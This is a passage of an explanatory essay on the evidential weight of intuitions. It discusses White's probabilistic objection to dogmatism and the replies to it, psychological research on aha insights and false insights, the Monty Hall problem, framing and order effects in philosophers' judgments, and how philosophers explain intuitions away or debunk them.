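Undercutting defeaters work in the same way. McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, discusses a table that is equally likely to be red or white. Whatever the table's colour, the light is red one time in three and white otherwise. A red table looks red in either light, but a white table looks red only in red light. When someone sees the table and it looks red, the likelihood ratio is 3, because a red table was certain to look red and a white one had a one in three chance of doing so. Confidence that the table is red therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

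If the person then discovers that the light is red, their confidence should go back to 0.5, since any table would look red in that light. If they had learned about the light before seeing the table, their confidence would have stayed at 0.5, because the light has nothing to do with the table's colour. The light is an undercutting defeater because it lowers confidence only by cancelling the support that came from the table's look. A rebutting defeater, such as a painter saying that he painted the table white, would be evidence that the table isn't red even for someone who had never seen it.

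An appearance can also support a claim against one rival but not against another. If a table looks red, that is evidence that it is red rather than white, but not that it is red rather than white and in red light. Before the person looks, the probability that the table is red is 0.5, and the probability that it is white and in red light is about 0.167. Afterwards, these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Both rise because the table's appearance rules out a white table in white light, but the first is still three times the second.

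Seeing a table that looks red raises the probability that the table is white and the light is misleading, because red light can make a white table look red. Roger White based an objection to dogmatism on a similar result.

### White's objection to dogmatism

James Pryor introduced dogmatism under that name in 2000. On this view, someone who seems to see a hand, and has no reason to suspect a plastic replica, can be justified in believing that it is a hand without prior justification for thinking that it is not a replica. White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that they do need independent justification for rejecting the replica. His argument is about perception, but a parallel one applies to phenomenal conservatism about intuitions.

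White's example is a fake hand that looks just like a real one. Jehle and Weatherson (2012) discuss the simplest form of the argument in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*. It replaces the fake hand with the hypothesis M (for "misleading") that it appears that P, but P is false. A is the claim that it appears that P.

1. M entails A, since M says that it appears that P.
2. Learning A therefore cannot make M less probable. It rules out only possibilities in which it does not appear that P, and M is not one of those. In symbols, Pr(M | A) = Pr(M)/Pr(A), which is at least as large as Pr(M).
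3. So learning A cannot make it more probable that M is false.
4. If P is true, M is false. A rational person therefore can't be more confident that P is true than that M is false.
5. So, after learning A, a person's confidence in P cannot exceed the confidence they had beforehand that M is false.

After a seeming, confidence that things are as they seem can be no higher than the prior confidence that M is false. In the psychologist's puzzle without fins, the prior probability that the upper line seems longer without being longer is 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.05. The viewer's confidence that the line is longer therefore cannot exceed 0.95, and it reaches 0.90. With fins, the limit is 0.525, and the viewer's confidence stays at 0.50.

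White gives another example, which Luca Moretti retells in *In defence of dogmatism*. Someone is about to be put to sleep, and knows that another person will then draw one of three cards at random. Depending on the card, that person will replace the sleeper's hands with fakes, leave them alone, or remove them and leave stumps. The sleeper should be 2/3 confident of not having fake hands on waking. When they wake, they lift an arm and seem to see a hand. This rules out stumps, and the other two cards were equally likely, so their confidence that the hand is not a fake should fall to 1/2. Their confidence that it is a real hand rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but it could not have gone above 2/3.

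Evidence for "this is a hand" can be evidence against "this is not a fake hand", even though the first claim entails the second. Evidence for a claim is not always evidence for everything the claim entails. McBride points out that learning that a playing card is black makes it more probable that it is the ace of spades, but no more probable that it is an ace. *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism*, a 2025 course handout on White's paper, compares the dogmatist's reasoning to the unconvincing argument that a painting must be the Mona Lisa, and not a forgery that looks exactly like it, because it looks like the Mona Lisa.

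This is a problem for dogmatists, who think that a person can become justified in believing that they have a hand just by seeming to see one. Dogmatists also think that whoever has justification for a claim has justification for what it obviously entails, so the person would then be justified in believing that the hand is not a fake. But the appearance can't have provided this justification, because it made a fake more probable. White concludes that the person must have had the justification already.

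### Having an appearance and noticing it

The argument treats the evidence as "it appears to me that this is a hand", which is a claim about the person's own mind. Moretti replies in *The Bayesian Objection* that dogmatists treat the appearance itself as the evidence, and its content, that this is a hand, is incompatible with the object being a fake. A person who has the appearance without thinking about it could therefore gain justification for rejecting the hypothesis that the object is a fake, even though believing that they have the appearance would slightly support that hypothesis.

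Moretti illustrates the difference with a room containing two red tables and two white ones, where a hidden red light makes one of the white tables look red. Someone who knows all this stands with closed eyes before a table chosen at random. They should be 1/2 confident that it is red and 3/4 confident that it is not the white table under the red light. If they learned that it looked red, both figures should become 2/3. According to Moretti, when the person opens their eyes and simply sees a table that looks red, they have enough justification to believe that it is red. Once they reflect that it *looks* red, the 2/3 figure applies, and they no longer have enough justification.

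It is hard to accept that noticing how the table looks could make such a difference, since the person knew about the hidden light all along and nothing about the table has changed. White anticipated a reply like Moretti's. He argues that if people should become less sure that a hand is not a fake when they are aware of how it looks, they should also become less sure when they have the same experience without considering how it looks. Moretti may be right about unreflective people, but he agrees that the belief about the appearance generally takes priority once someone has it. Anyone who asks how much their intuition is worth has already noticed it, so White's ceiling applies to them.

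In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, Miller thinks that Moretti has identified the wrong fault, since a Bayesian always updates on a claim and never on a bare experience. Miller proposes that someone who seems to see a hand should raise their confidence in "I have hands" directly, as well as in "it appears that I have hands". This removes the ceiling. Bayes' rule determines how the rest of a person's beliefs should change after an experience has changed one of them, but not which belief the experience should change first.

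This reply is consistent, but on the strictest version of Bayesianism, a person who updates on "I have hands" becomes certain of it, and later evidence about fake hands could hardly shake that certainty. Miller therefore prefers Richard Jeffrey's version, in which an experience can raise confidence to a figure below 1. But this version doesn't determine what the figure should be. In the psychologist's puzzle, a viewer might become 0.99 confident on seeing the line, although a tenth of equal pairs give the same impression and the correct figure is 0.90. Miller accepts that what a person already knows can limit how far their confidence should rise, so he could say that this viewer has made a mistake. But to identify the mistake, he would have to ask how often equal lines look unequal, which means using the likelihood ratio again.

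### Can confidence in both a claim and its denial go up?

Step 3 of White's argument assumes that if a person becomes more confident in M, they must become less confident that M is false. Pryor questions this. A person who knows that a coin is fair has good reason to be 0.5 confident of heads, but it may be misleading to give the same figure to a person who has no evidence about a question. Tucker calls the first kind of doubt *risk* and the second *uncertainty*. To represent uncertainty, Pryor proposes a system in which confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial can add up to less than 1. Some confidence is then left over, so an appearance can raise confidence in both.

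Pryor also has a more general reason to think that White's objection must contain a mistake. Suppose that being justified in believing P always required prior justification for rejecting everything that could undercut it. Other things could undercut that prior justification, so it would need further justification, and so on without end. Denying that some of these things are undercutting defeaters would stop the regress, but that is implausible too.

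Jehle and Weatherson reach a result like Pryor's by using intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians and philosophers prefer to standard logic. In intuitionistic logic, "either p or not-p" is not a logical truth, so in the corresponding probability theory the probabilities of p and not-p can add up to less than 1. Martin Smith, in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, gives an example in which a hypothesis like M and its denial each start at 1/3, with the remaining third assigned to neither. When the appearance occurs, both rise to 1/2. Jehle and Weatherson also prove that someone who merely gives intuitionistic logic some chance of being correct can have confidences that behave this way, so a dogmatist need not be convinced that it is correct.

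Smith replies that the dogmatist must doubt not only a general law of logic but also particular instances of it that nobody has any reason to doubt. In his example, a person checks whether they have a mole on their left thigh, and the hypothesis is that they are a brain in a vat to whom it appears that they do. To block White's argument, the person must be less than certain that this hypothesis is either true or not true, and must hold that the appearance of a mole would make them more certain of this. Worst of all, they must be less than certain that it either does or does not appear to them that there is a mole.

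One might defend such doubts by saying that nobody could ever verify whether they are a brain in a vat. Smith answers that White's argument works just as well with a fake plastic mole glued to the thigh, which is easy to check. Whether a faint mark looks like a mole could also be unclear, but the dogmatist would need similar doubts about whether it seems to someone that they are sitting down or have two hands. These consequences make the appeal to intuitionistic logic look much less attractive.

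Smith also doubts that the problem has much to do with Bayesianism. A person who seriously feared being a brain in a vat that was being fed the appearance of a mole would not be reassured by rolling up their trousers and seeming to find one. This is obvious without any appeal to probability, and Smith argues that any adequate theory of evidence should have this result. If he is right, Pryor's system has the same problem, because Pryor designed it to let the appearance count against the hypothesis that predicts it. Pryor's distinction between risk and uncertainty is still worth keeping, because a person with no idea how often a kind of intuition misleads shouldn't pretend to know that the figure is 0.10.

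### Trust by default

The ceiling therefore seems secure, at least for people who treat the fact that something seems true to them as evidence. But this does not show that their justification for believing P is *based on* prior justification for thinking that M is false. Nico Silins distinguishes what must be in place before a person can have some justification from what that justification rests on. McBride (2017), in *Interim Review*, illustrates the distinction with the claim that there is no largest prime number. Perhaps every thinker always has justification for believing this, because they could in principle prove it. Then nobody could be justified in believing that they have hands without also having justification for the claim about primes, but their justification for believing that they have hands would not rest on their justification for that claim.

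Moretti finds the comparison unpersuasive. The claim about primes has no bearing on hands, but the ceiling depends directly on how probable a misleading appearance was. The natural explanation is that confidence in P depends on ruling such appearances out. He also points out that a dogmatist who follows Silins has to explain how ordinary people come to have justification for rejecting every kind of illusion, including many they have never thought of.

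White suggests an answer that a dogmatist could accept. Perhaps people are entitled to assume that their faculties are generally reliable unless they have reason to doubt it. They wouldn't need to have checked this or even thought about it. White says that perceptual beliefs would then be justified "in just the circumstances that the dogmatist claims". A person who seems to see a hand could believe that it is one, but a person who has learned about the three cards could not. The remaining dispute, over whether trust in one's faculties is part of what justifies the belief, makes little difference to what anyone should believe about their hands.

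This matters more for intuitions, because default trust might be justified for eyesight but not for every other kind of seeming. Huemer would extend it to all seemings. But even default trust doesn't justify high confidence in an intuition when there is evidence that intuitions of its kind are often wrong. Suppose someone has yet to consider an unfamiliar moral principle, and thinks there is a 0.3 probability that it will seem true but be false. If they learn only that it seems true, their confidence in it can't rise above 0.7. An unusually strong impression could raise their confidence further, but only if such impressions are less often misleading.

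## Is a stronger feeling of insight a better sign of truth?

Psychologists have measured how often strong impressions mislead people, mostly using puzzles. They study the "aha" moment, when a solution comes to mind suddenly after a struggle and feels certain. Most philosophical intuitions instead seem obvious at once. But puzzles have known answers, so researchers can count how often a solution that feels certain is wrong.

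In Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right*, the psychologist Carola Salvi warns that people might trust their insights only because they hear about the great discoveries and not the failures. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues tested how often insights are right in four experiments with anagrams, picture puzzles and other brain-teasers, reported in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (2016). In one kind of puzzle, people saw three words, such as pine, crab and sauce, and looked for a fourth that forms a compound with each (apple). Participants had 15 seconds per problem, and said after each answer whether they had reasoned it out or it had come to them suddenly. Sudden answers were right more often in all four experiments. Big Think's *'A-ha!' Moments vs. Analysis* gives the figures as 93.7 per cent for insight and 78.3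 per cent for analysis, or odds of about 15 to 1 and 3.6 to 1.

Salvi and her colleagues suggest that an insight reaches awareness only after an unconscious search has finished, whereas someone reasoning step by step can run out of time and guess. This fits the errors people made, since failed analysis produced relatively more wrong answers and failed insight relatively more blanks. If the explanation is right, the 15-second limit may account for some of the gap, and a philosopher who has years to think about a question doesn't face that pressure to guess.

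A larger test, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, gave three kinds of word puzzle to about 430 people. On the three-word puzzles, 63 per cent of insight answers were right, against 38 per cent of analytic ones. On a task called TriBond, insight answers were right twice as often as analytic ones (38 against 19 per cent), but most were still wrong.

A stronger feeling of insight also tends to be a better sign that a solution is correct. Danek and Wiley (2017) asked people to work out how magic tricks were done, an experiment described by Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*. Wrong solutions seldom came with an aha, and when they did, people felt less surprise, pleasure and confidence than with correct ones. In another experiment, people squeezed a device when they had an aha, and the harder they squeezed,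 the more likely they were to be right. However, the effect varies from task to task, and most of the evidence comes from verbal puzzles, according to *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (2026).

### Attaching the feeling to an unrelated claim

If people use the aha feeling as a sign of truth, an aha from one source might make something else seem true. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested this with 15 claims that are hard to prove or disprove. A participant might see "Free will is a powerful ____" and have 15 seconds to unscramble "oinliusl" into "illusion". The participant then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether solving the anagram had produced an aha.

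The psychologists recruited 1,500 Americans, and then another 1,500 to repeat the experiment. In the first group, claims that came with an aha got an average rating of 7.21, and the others got 6.35. In the second, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. Psychologists often express such differences as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here *d* was about 0.24, so the aha raised the ratings only slightly. Laukkonen and three of these colleagues had found in 2020 that irrelevant insights also make mundane facts more believable.

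Participants reported the aha after rating the claim, so perhaps they were more inclined to report one when the claim already seemed true. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that participants reported about as many ahas for the most believed claims as for the least believed. The researchers also ran a second experiment, with 676 people in the analysis, in which some participants solved the anagram ten seconds before they saw the claim. Without the delay, participants rated claims higher when they had an aha than when they didn't (7.54 against 6.60), but with the delay the ratings were almost the same (6.20 against 6.02).

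The comparison is imperfect because people in the delay group unscrambled a word on its own, while the others were completing a sentence. Part of the others' aha may have come from seeing the sentence make sense. When the psychologists looked only at correctly solved anagrams, they also found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the effect of the aha. Still, the main result appeared in three separate samples, and it gives people a reason to ask where a feeling of insight came from. A reader who feels one at the end of a philosophical argument may be responding to a clever example rather than to the conclusion.

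### Insights that are false

Grimmer and her colleagues found a way to produce false insights. In their first experiment, 150 students memorised lists of ten related words, such as flowerpot, shovel and seedling. They then tried to solve four anagrams, one of which was a trap. For this list, the trap was a scramble of ENDANGER arranged to look like GARDENER, which shares all but one of its letters. Students gave a wrong answer with an aha moment on 37 per cent of the traps, but on only 7 to 9 per cent of the other anagrams.

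The trap depended on both the list and the scramble. In a second experiment, with 150 people online, the rate of false insights on the traps was 24 per cent when the list suggested the wrong word and the scramble also resembled it. The rate was 12 per cent when only the list suggested the wrong word, 7 per cent when only the scramble resembled it, and 9 per cent when neither did.

False insights felt slightly weaker than true ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, students gave true insights an average strength of 6.12 and false ones 5.81. In the second experiment, the averages were 6.06 and 5.43. These differences are real but too small to be much help in deciding whether to believe an insight of strength 6.

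The first experiment used two sets of words. With one set, students solved only 4 per cent of the traps correctly, and gave a wrong answer with an aha on 39 per cent. From these published figures, at most 4 in 43 of the ahas on those traps were right, or under 10 per cent, even if every correct answer came with an aha. With the other set, the maximum was 44 per cent. An aha is a good sign of truth in ordinary puzzles, but it was a bad one here, and the students could not tell this from the feeling. So the likelihood ratio of an insight depends on the kind of problem as well as on how strong the insight is.

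### The Monty Hall problem

Some problems mislead people even when no experimenter is trying to. The best known is the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game show host. A player chooses one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a different door with a goat behind it, then lets the player switch to the remaining door. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, most people think switching makes no difference. When Granberg and Brown (1995) put the problem to 228 people, 87 per cent stayed with their first door.

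In fact, switching doubles the player's chance of winning. Suppose the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 3.

1. At the start, the car is equally likely to be behind each door, so each has a probability of 1/3.
2. If the car is behind door 1, the host could open door 2 or door 3. Assuming that he chooses at random, he opens door 3 with probability 1/2. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, so the probability is 1. If it is behind door 3, he never opens that door.
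3. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3 is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probability that it is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
4. Once he has opened door 3, these are the only possibilities left, and the second is twice as probable as the first. So door 2 has a probability of 2/3, and door 1 has a probability of 1/3.

A player who always switches loses only when the first choice was right, which happens a third of the time.

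*Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* describes a common explanation of the mistake, which is that people see two closed doors and wrongly assume that each is equally likely to hide the car. The assumption would be correct if the host had forgotten where the car was, opened door 3 at random and happened to reveal a goat. That result would be equally likely whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the chances would be even. People may be applying a sensible rule to a case where the host's knowledge makes it fail.

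In the Monty Hall problem, the intuition that staying and switching are equally likely to win is so widespread that asking more people would only seem to confirm it. Anyone who doubts that switching is better can play a few hundred rounds with a friend and three cards. Staying will win about a third of them.

### Do philosophers have better intuitions?

Researchers can check whether people's answers to a moral dilemma depend on things that shouldn't matter, even though nobody can play the dilemma a few hundred times to find out which answer wins. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) did this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

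In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other has a 1/4 chance of saving everyone and a 3/4 chance of saving no one. Some participants read a version that described the same outcomes as numbers of deaths. Among philosophers whose first scenario was about deaths, 79 per cent chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first scenario was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. The versions were assigned at random, so the gap of 47 percentage points suggests that the wording determined the choice of about half the philosophers, if not more.

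David Mandel has suggested that these choices may be reasonable, because people could take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect when people went on to see a similar scenario with the opposite wording. Instead, people's choices moved closer to an even split.

The other test varied the order of two dilemmas about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, the average rating of diverting the boxcar was 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.62). Ratings of pushing the hiker hardly changed (*d* = 0.18).

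Philosophers were as susceptible to the order of the cases as everyone else. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent of those who saw Switch first rated the two actions in their pair as equally good or bad, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of all participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case. These people took about twice as long over the boxcar dilemmas, but order affected them just as much. Being familiar with such dilemmas, or having had a stable opinion about them beforehand, didn't reduce the effect either.

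One earlier result did not replicate. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases even affected whether philosophers accepted the general principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. After one order 62 per cent accepted it, and after the other 46 per cent did. In the 2015 study the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Philosophers' opinions about principles may be steadier than their reactions to cases, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman regard the evidence as mixed.

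### Distrust and stability

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues for distrusting such intuitions in general. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* cites his book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* for the view that differences in intuitions between groups would have dramatic implications for philosophy. If people from two cultures, or people who read the cases in different orders, reach opposite verdicts about the same case, some of them must be wrong, even though the case may seem equally clear to all of them. Machery also stresses that philosophers' cases are unlike the situations people have practice in judging. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about most such cases.

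Joshua Knobe expected the experiments to support this kind of distrust and was surprised when they didn't. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe 2021) reviews several well-known effects that nearly vanished in larger samples. One concerned Mr Truetemp, who doesn't know that a device in his head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Whether people thought he *knew* the temperature had seemed to depend on which case they read just before.

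| What the researchers varied | First result | Larger or later test |
|---|---|---|
| A disgusting drink before moral judgments | *d* = 1.22, 57 people | Negligible effect, 1,137 people |
| Washing hands after a disgusting film scene | *d* = −0.85 | *d* = 0.01 |
| The case read before Mr Truetemp's | Barely significant | Almost identical answers, 1,626 people |
| Tricky arithmetic before moral dilemmas | Barely significant | *d* = 0.14, 729 people |

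An analysis of 51 studies of disgust and moral judgment, with 5,102 participants, found an average effect of 0.11. The average fell to −0.01 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Knobe accepts that the order in which people read the boxcar dilemmas affects their judgments, but argues that the effect is narrow. Reading Push first changes what people think about Switch, but reading Switch first has little or no effect on what they think about Push. When researchers replaced Switch with a case in which pushing three people out of the way causes one other person's death, they found no effect of order. The disease scenario does not count against Knobe's claim, because its versions are worded differently, and he distinguishes inconsistency of that kind from instability.

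Intuitions also vary less between groups than early studies suggested. Machery and his colleagues found that people in four cultures tended to deny that a belief that is true by luck, as in the case of the stopped clock, was knowledge. Knobe praises this research in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*. Researchers examined 14 cases in which others had suspected a difference between men and women, and found a difference in only one.

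Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, respond that Knobe paints a "radically misleading portrait" of the research, and list many studies that find differences. Knobe agrees that some of these differences are real. For example, 42 per cent of those with the lowest score on a test of reflective thinking said that people could not have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything, compared with 63 per cent of those with the highest score. Much of the dispute is about how large a difference must be to matter.

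Knobe's evidence that intuitions are stable is a good reply to anyone who thinks they shift with incidental factors such as a smell in the room. It doesn't show that intuitions are accurate, and Knobe doesn't say that it does. On the question about free will, 47 per cent of people across the world said yes and 53 per cent said no, with no significant difference between regions. If there is a correct answer, about half the people in every region are wrong.

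### Calibrating intuitions without an answer key

Some psychologists think that a feeling of insight shows how well a new idea fits with what a person has already learned. This would explain why the feeling is a good sign that an anagram solution is right, since people have had their spelling corrected for years. Grimmer and her colleagues point out that if the past knowledge is wrong, the insight will be wrong too. In ethics and metaphysics, people rarely get such clear correction from the facts, so a powerful insight may reflect little more than a good fit with their upbringing or favourite theory.

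The Nobel-winning mathematician John Nash once believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. When someone asked why, he said that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". Even people without delusions may overrate ideas that arrive with an aha. *The Aha! Glow* (2026) reports that in creative tasks with no single right answer, insight biases people's judgments of how good an idea is.

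*Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy* (Talbot, 2010) compares intuition with eyesight. People know roughly when their eyes will mislead them, for instance when an object is far away or they are very tired. Philosophers have no similar account of when intuitions fail. They know that intuitions about infinite sets are especially prone to error, but they can find mistaken intuitions in every part of philosophy.

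To fix this, someone would have to calibrate intuitions, which means finding out how often claims that seem true to a given degree are true. They would need a collection of true and false philosophical claims whose status is known from something other than the intuitions being tested, and a record of how strongly each claim struck people before anyone worked out the answer. The collection would have to include failures such as naive comprehension, which seemed obvious but was false, because a likelihood ratio can't be worked out from successes alone.

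Robert Cummins, whom Talbot discusses, doubts that checking intuitions would help, because philosophers could check them only where they already had the answers by other means, and there they wouldn't need the intuitions. This seems too pessimistic, since someone can test a thermometer in ice and in boiling water and then use it at temperatures in between. But that works only because the thermometer works the same way throughout the range. A good record of intuitions about logic or probability would support trusting moral intuitions only if similar mental processes produced both kinds of intuition.

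Talbot argues that philosophers need psychology to find out whether stronger intuitions are more likely to be true. They can't discover this by introspection, because intuitions come at least partly from unconscious processes. He recommends also studying everyday intuitions, such as those about how to classify animals or what other people are likely to do. For now, it is reasonable to give a strong moral intuition more weight than a faint one, other things being equal, but nobody has the data to say precisely how often a strong one is right.

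## What does it take to explain an intuition away?

Nobody knows how often strong moral or metaphysical intuitions are right, so philosophers who distrust one usually try to *explain it away*. This means explaining why people would have the intuition even if it were false, so that having it no longer supports its content. Finding a cause isn't enough, since every intuition presumably has one, including the intuition that 2 + 2 = 4. When someone sees a cat on the couch, light from the cat reaches their eyes and sets off activity in the visual part of the brain. That explains why there seems to be a cat, but it gives no reason to doubt that there is one.

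### Confusing one principle with another

Ichikawa (2009), in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, starts from Ernest Sosa's attempt to explain away *sensitivity*, the principle that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A brain in a vat would still believe that it was not one, so if sensitivity is true, nobody knows that they are not a brain in a vat. Sosa preferred *safety*, the principle that a person knows something only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Someone in ordinary surroundings could not easily have been a brain in a vat, so their belief that they aren't one can count as knowledge.

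Sosa tried to explain why sensitivity still sounds right. The conditionals in sensitivity and safety are *contrapositives*, related as "if A, then B" is to "if not B, then not A". Such pairs are equivalent in elementary logic, but they need not be when they concern what *would* happen. "If the tap were leaking, it would not be both leaking and tightly closed" is true. Its contrapositive, "If the tap were both leaking and tightly closed, it would not be leaking", is absurd. Sosa suggested that people recognise that safety is true, overlook this difference, and endorse sensitivity by mistake.

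Ichikawa argues that this explanation works only if people do tend to confuse such conditionals and the tendency predicts the intuition that sensitivity is true. He thinks Sosa has fairly good grounds for both claims. But meeting these two conditions isn't enough to explain the intuition away. Someone could also predict the intuition by saying that people are good at recognising truths about knowledge and that sensitivity is one of them, but this would vindicate the intuition.

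Ichikawa therefore adds that the explanation must not rely on the truth of the intuition. Roughly, he requires that people would have had the intuition even if its content had been false. His example is someone who thinks that the video game character Sonic collected gold coins. Sonic collected gold rings, and this person has confused him with Mario, who did collect coins. The confusion would have produced the same belief whatever Sonic collected.

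A defender of sensitivity could agree that people treat contrapositives alike, but say that they are right to do so and that the tap example is misleading. The tendency would then explain how people recognise a truth. Sosa therefore needs a separate argument that the tendency leads to error, which he provides by offering counterexamples to sensitivity.

Ichikawa doubts that even all three conditions are enough. Suppose someone has seen many emeralds, all of them green, and concludes that every emerald is green. They would have concluded the same even if a few emeralds still underground were blue. If that were enough to explain their conclusion away, nobody could learn a general truth from experience. The likelihood ratio is a better guide here. If many emeralds were not green, people would probably have found one by now, so the green ones they have seen still favour the conclusion.

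### Explanations with weak psychology

Philosophers often neglect the condition that the psychological claim be true. In an example from John Hawthorne, someone reads in *The Times* that Manchester United won but hasn't read *The Guardian*'s report of the match. If they know that United won, they can deduce that either both papers reported the win correctly or *The Guardian* made a mistake. Yet it seems that they don't know this.

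Hawthorne's theory implies that they do. He explains the contrary intuition by saying that people notice that the knowledge is useless and wrongly conclude that it isn't knowledge. Someone who knows that a friend will visit either Paris or Rome can infer Rome on hearing that the friend won't go to Paris. But a reader who opened *The Guardian* and saw that United had lost could not just infer that *The Guardian* was wrong, since they would now have reason to doubt *The Times*.

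Ichikawa replies that if he knows that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, he also knows that Obama was born in Hawaii or Rhode Island. That knowledge is just as useless, but nobody feels that he lacks it. Hawthorne could restrict his claim to statements that raise the possibility of error. But some philosophers think people are right to deny knowledge in those cases, so Hawthorne could no longer assume that the tendency to deny it is a mistake.

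Jason Stanley holds that whether a person knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for that person. In one of his cases, Hannah must deposit her pay by Saturday, and she phones Bill to ask whether the bank will be open that day. Bill says that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and Hannah concludes that he doesn't really know. She seems to be right, but Stanley's theory implies that Bill does know, because he has nothing at stake. Stanley explains the intuition away by saying that Hannah really wants to find out whether Bill's evidence would be good enough for someone in her position, and it wouldn't be.

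This requires people to mix up the question they ask with the question they care about, and Ichikawa doubts that they generally do. Suppose he asks whether he looks hip, because he hopes to impress his friend Katherine. He hears that Katherine is in a bad mood and nothing will impress her. That answers the question he cares about, but it doesn't make it seem to him that he looks bad.

Tamara Horowitz relied on better evidence in 1998, when she tried to explain a moral intuition. It seems right to save five drowning people rather than one who is drowning elsewhere. It seems wrong to drive over a man trapped on the road in order to reach the five, although one person dies and five live in both cases. Horowitz traced the difference to the way people treat gains and losses, which psychologists have studied with choices like these:

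- A person receives $300, and can then take another $100 or toss a coin for another $200. Most people take the $100.
- A person receives $500, and must then give back $100 or toss a coin to decide whether to give back $200 or nothing. Most people toss the coin.

Both are choices between a certain $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500. Horowitz suggests that when all six people are drowning, each rescue feels like a gain. The man on the road would otherwise live, so his death feels like a loss, and people give losses more weight than gains.

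Ichikawa thinks Horowitz's explanation succeeds, but the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains may not be strong enough. For one death to outweigh five rescues, people would have to weigh a loss about five times as heavily as an equal gain. In experiments with money, they typically weigh it about twice as heavily. The ratio may be higher for lives, but Horowitz's explanation needs evidence that it is.

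### Rejecting an intuition without explaining it

Ichikawa also argues that explaining intuitions away matters less than many philosophers think. Almost everyone agrees that some intuitions are mistaken. A philosopher with good reasons for a theory therefore has good reasons to think that any intuition against it is mistaken, even without knowing where the intuition comes from. Similarly, physicists don't have to explain why people hold false beliefs about physics before rejecting those beliefs.

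Stephen Stich disagrees. When early surveys suggested that East Asians and Westerners had different intuitions about knowledge, he argued that much of philosophers' work belonged "in the rubbish bin" unless they could explain why so many people were wrong. Ichikawa responds by imagining a survey in which one population tends to think the Earth is less than a million years old. He would not know why they thought so, but he would conclude that they were unreliable about the Earth's age, not that geology was in doubt.

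A critic might say that philosophy is different because people can judge its examples without special evidence. Ichikawa replies that people also make mistakes about probability, which needs no special evidence either. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, many people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. We can keep the laws of probability without knowing why people make this mistake.

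These examples are convincing because we have overwhelming independent evidence of the Earth's age and a simple proof about Linda. Few philosophical theories have support of that kind. When the case for a theory consists mostly of other intuitions, an unexplained intuition against it keeps its weight as evidence, and the theory's defenders have to show that their intuitions outweigh it. Ichikawa advises them to admit that they are accepting a counterintuitive result rather than invent a weak explanation for the intuition.

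He agrees that explanations help people who are undecided. They can also persuade someone when other arguments fail. A man in love may dismiss all evidence that the woman he loves is untrustworthy. A friend might do better to remind him that whenever he falls in love, he thinks the woman is trustworthy whether she is or not.

### "You just believe that because …"

The friend in this example gives a *debunking argument*, which challenges a belief by describing how it came about. In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo imagine a person who believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then learns that they have a virus that makes its hosts believe this. The discovery leaves the person without any reason to think sunlight is dangerous, though it isn't evidence that sunlight is safe.

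Roger White's *You Just Believe That Because …* (2010) distinguishes *blocking* from *undermining* debunkers. According to a blocking debunker, a belief's origin prevented it from ever being justified, whether or not the believer knew about the origin. Henry's belief in evolution, which he took from a tarot reader, is a plausible example. According to an undermining debunker, the belief may have been justified, but the believer loses this justification on learning where the belief came from, as with the person who hears about a red lamp.

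Suppose Jack looks angry to Jill only because she already believes he is. Huemer's critics think this history keeps his looking angry from justifying her belief, even if she doesn't know about it, while his supporters think it could only undermine her justification once she learns of it. A reader deciding whether to keep trusting an intuition needs only an argument that its origin undermines it, because anyone who has heard the debunking story knows about the origin.

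Some causal stories don't explain the beliefs they appear to explain. White's example is a party that lets in only people who believe a certain claim. The rule explains why everyone at the party believes the claim, but not why any particular guest does. One guest may have studied the evidence for years and another may have guessed. A guest who hears about the rule should stop treating the agreement in the room as evidence, but learns nothing about where their own belief came from. Saying that people without an intuition died out or left the profession may likewise explain why the intuition is widespread without explaining why any particular person has it.

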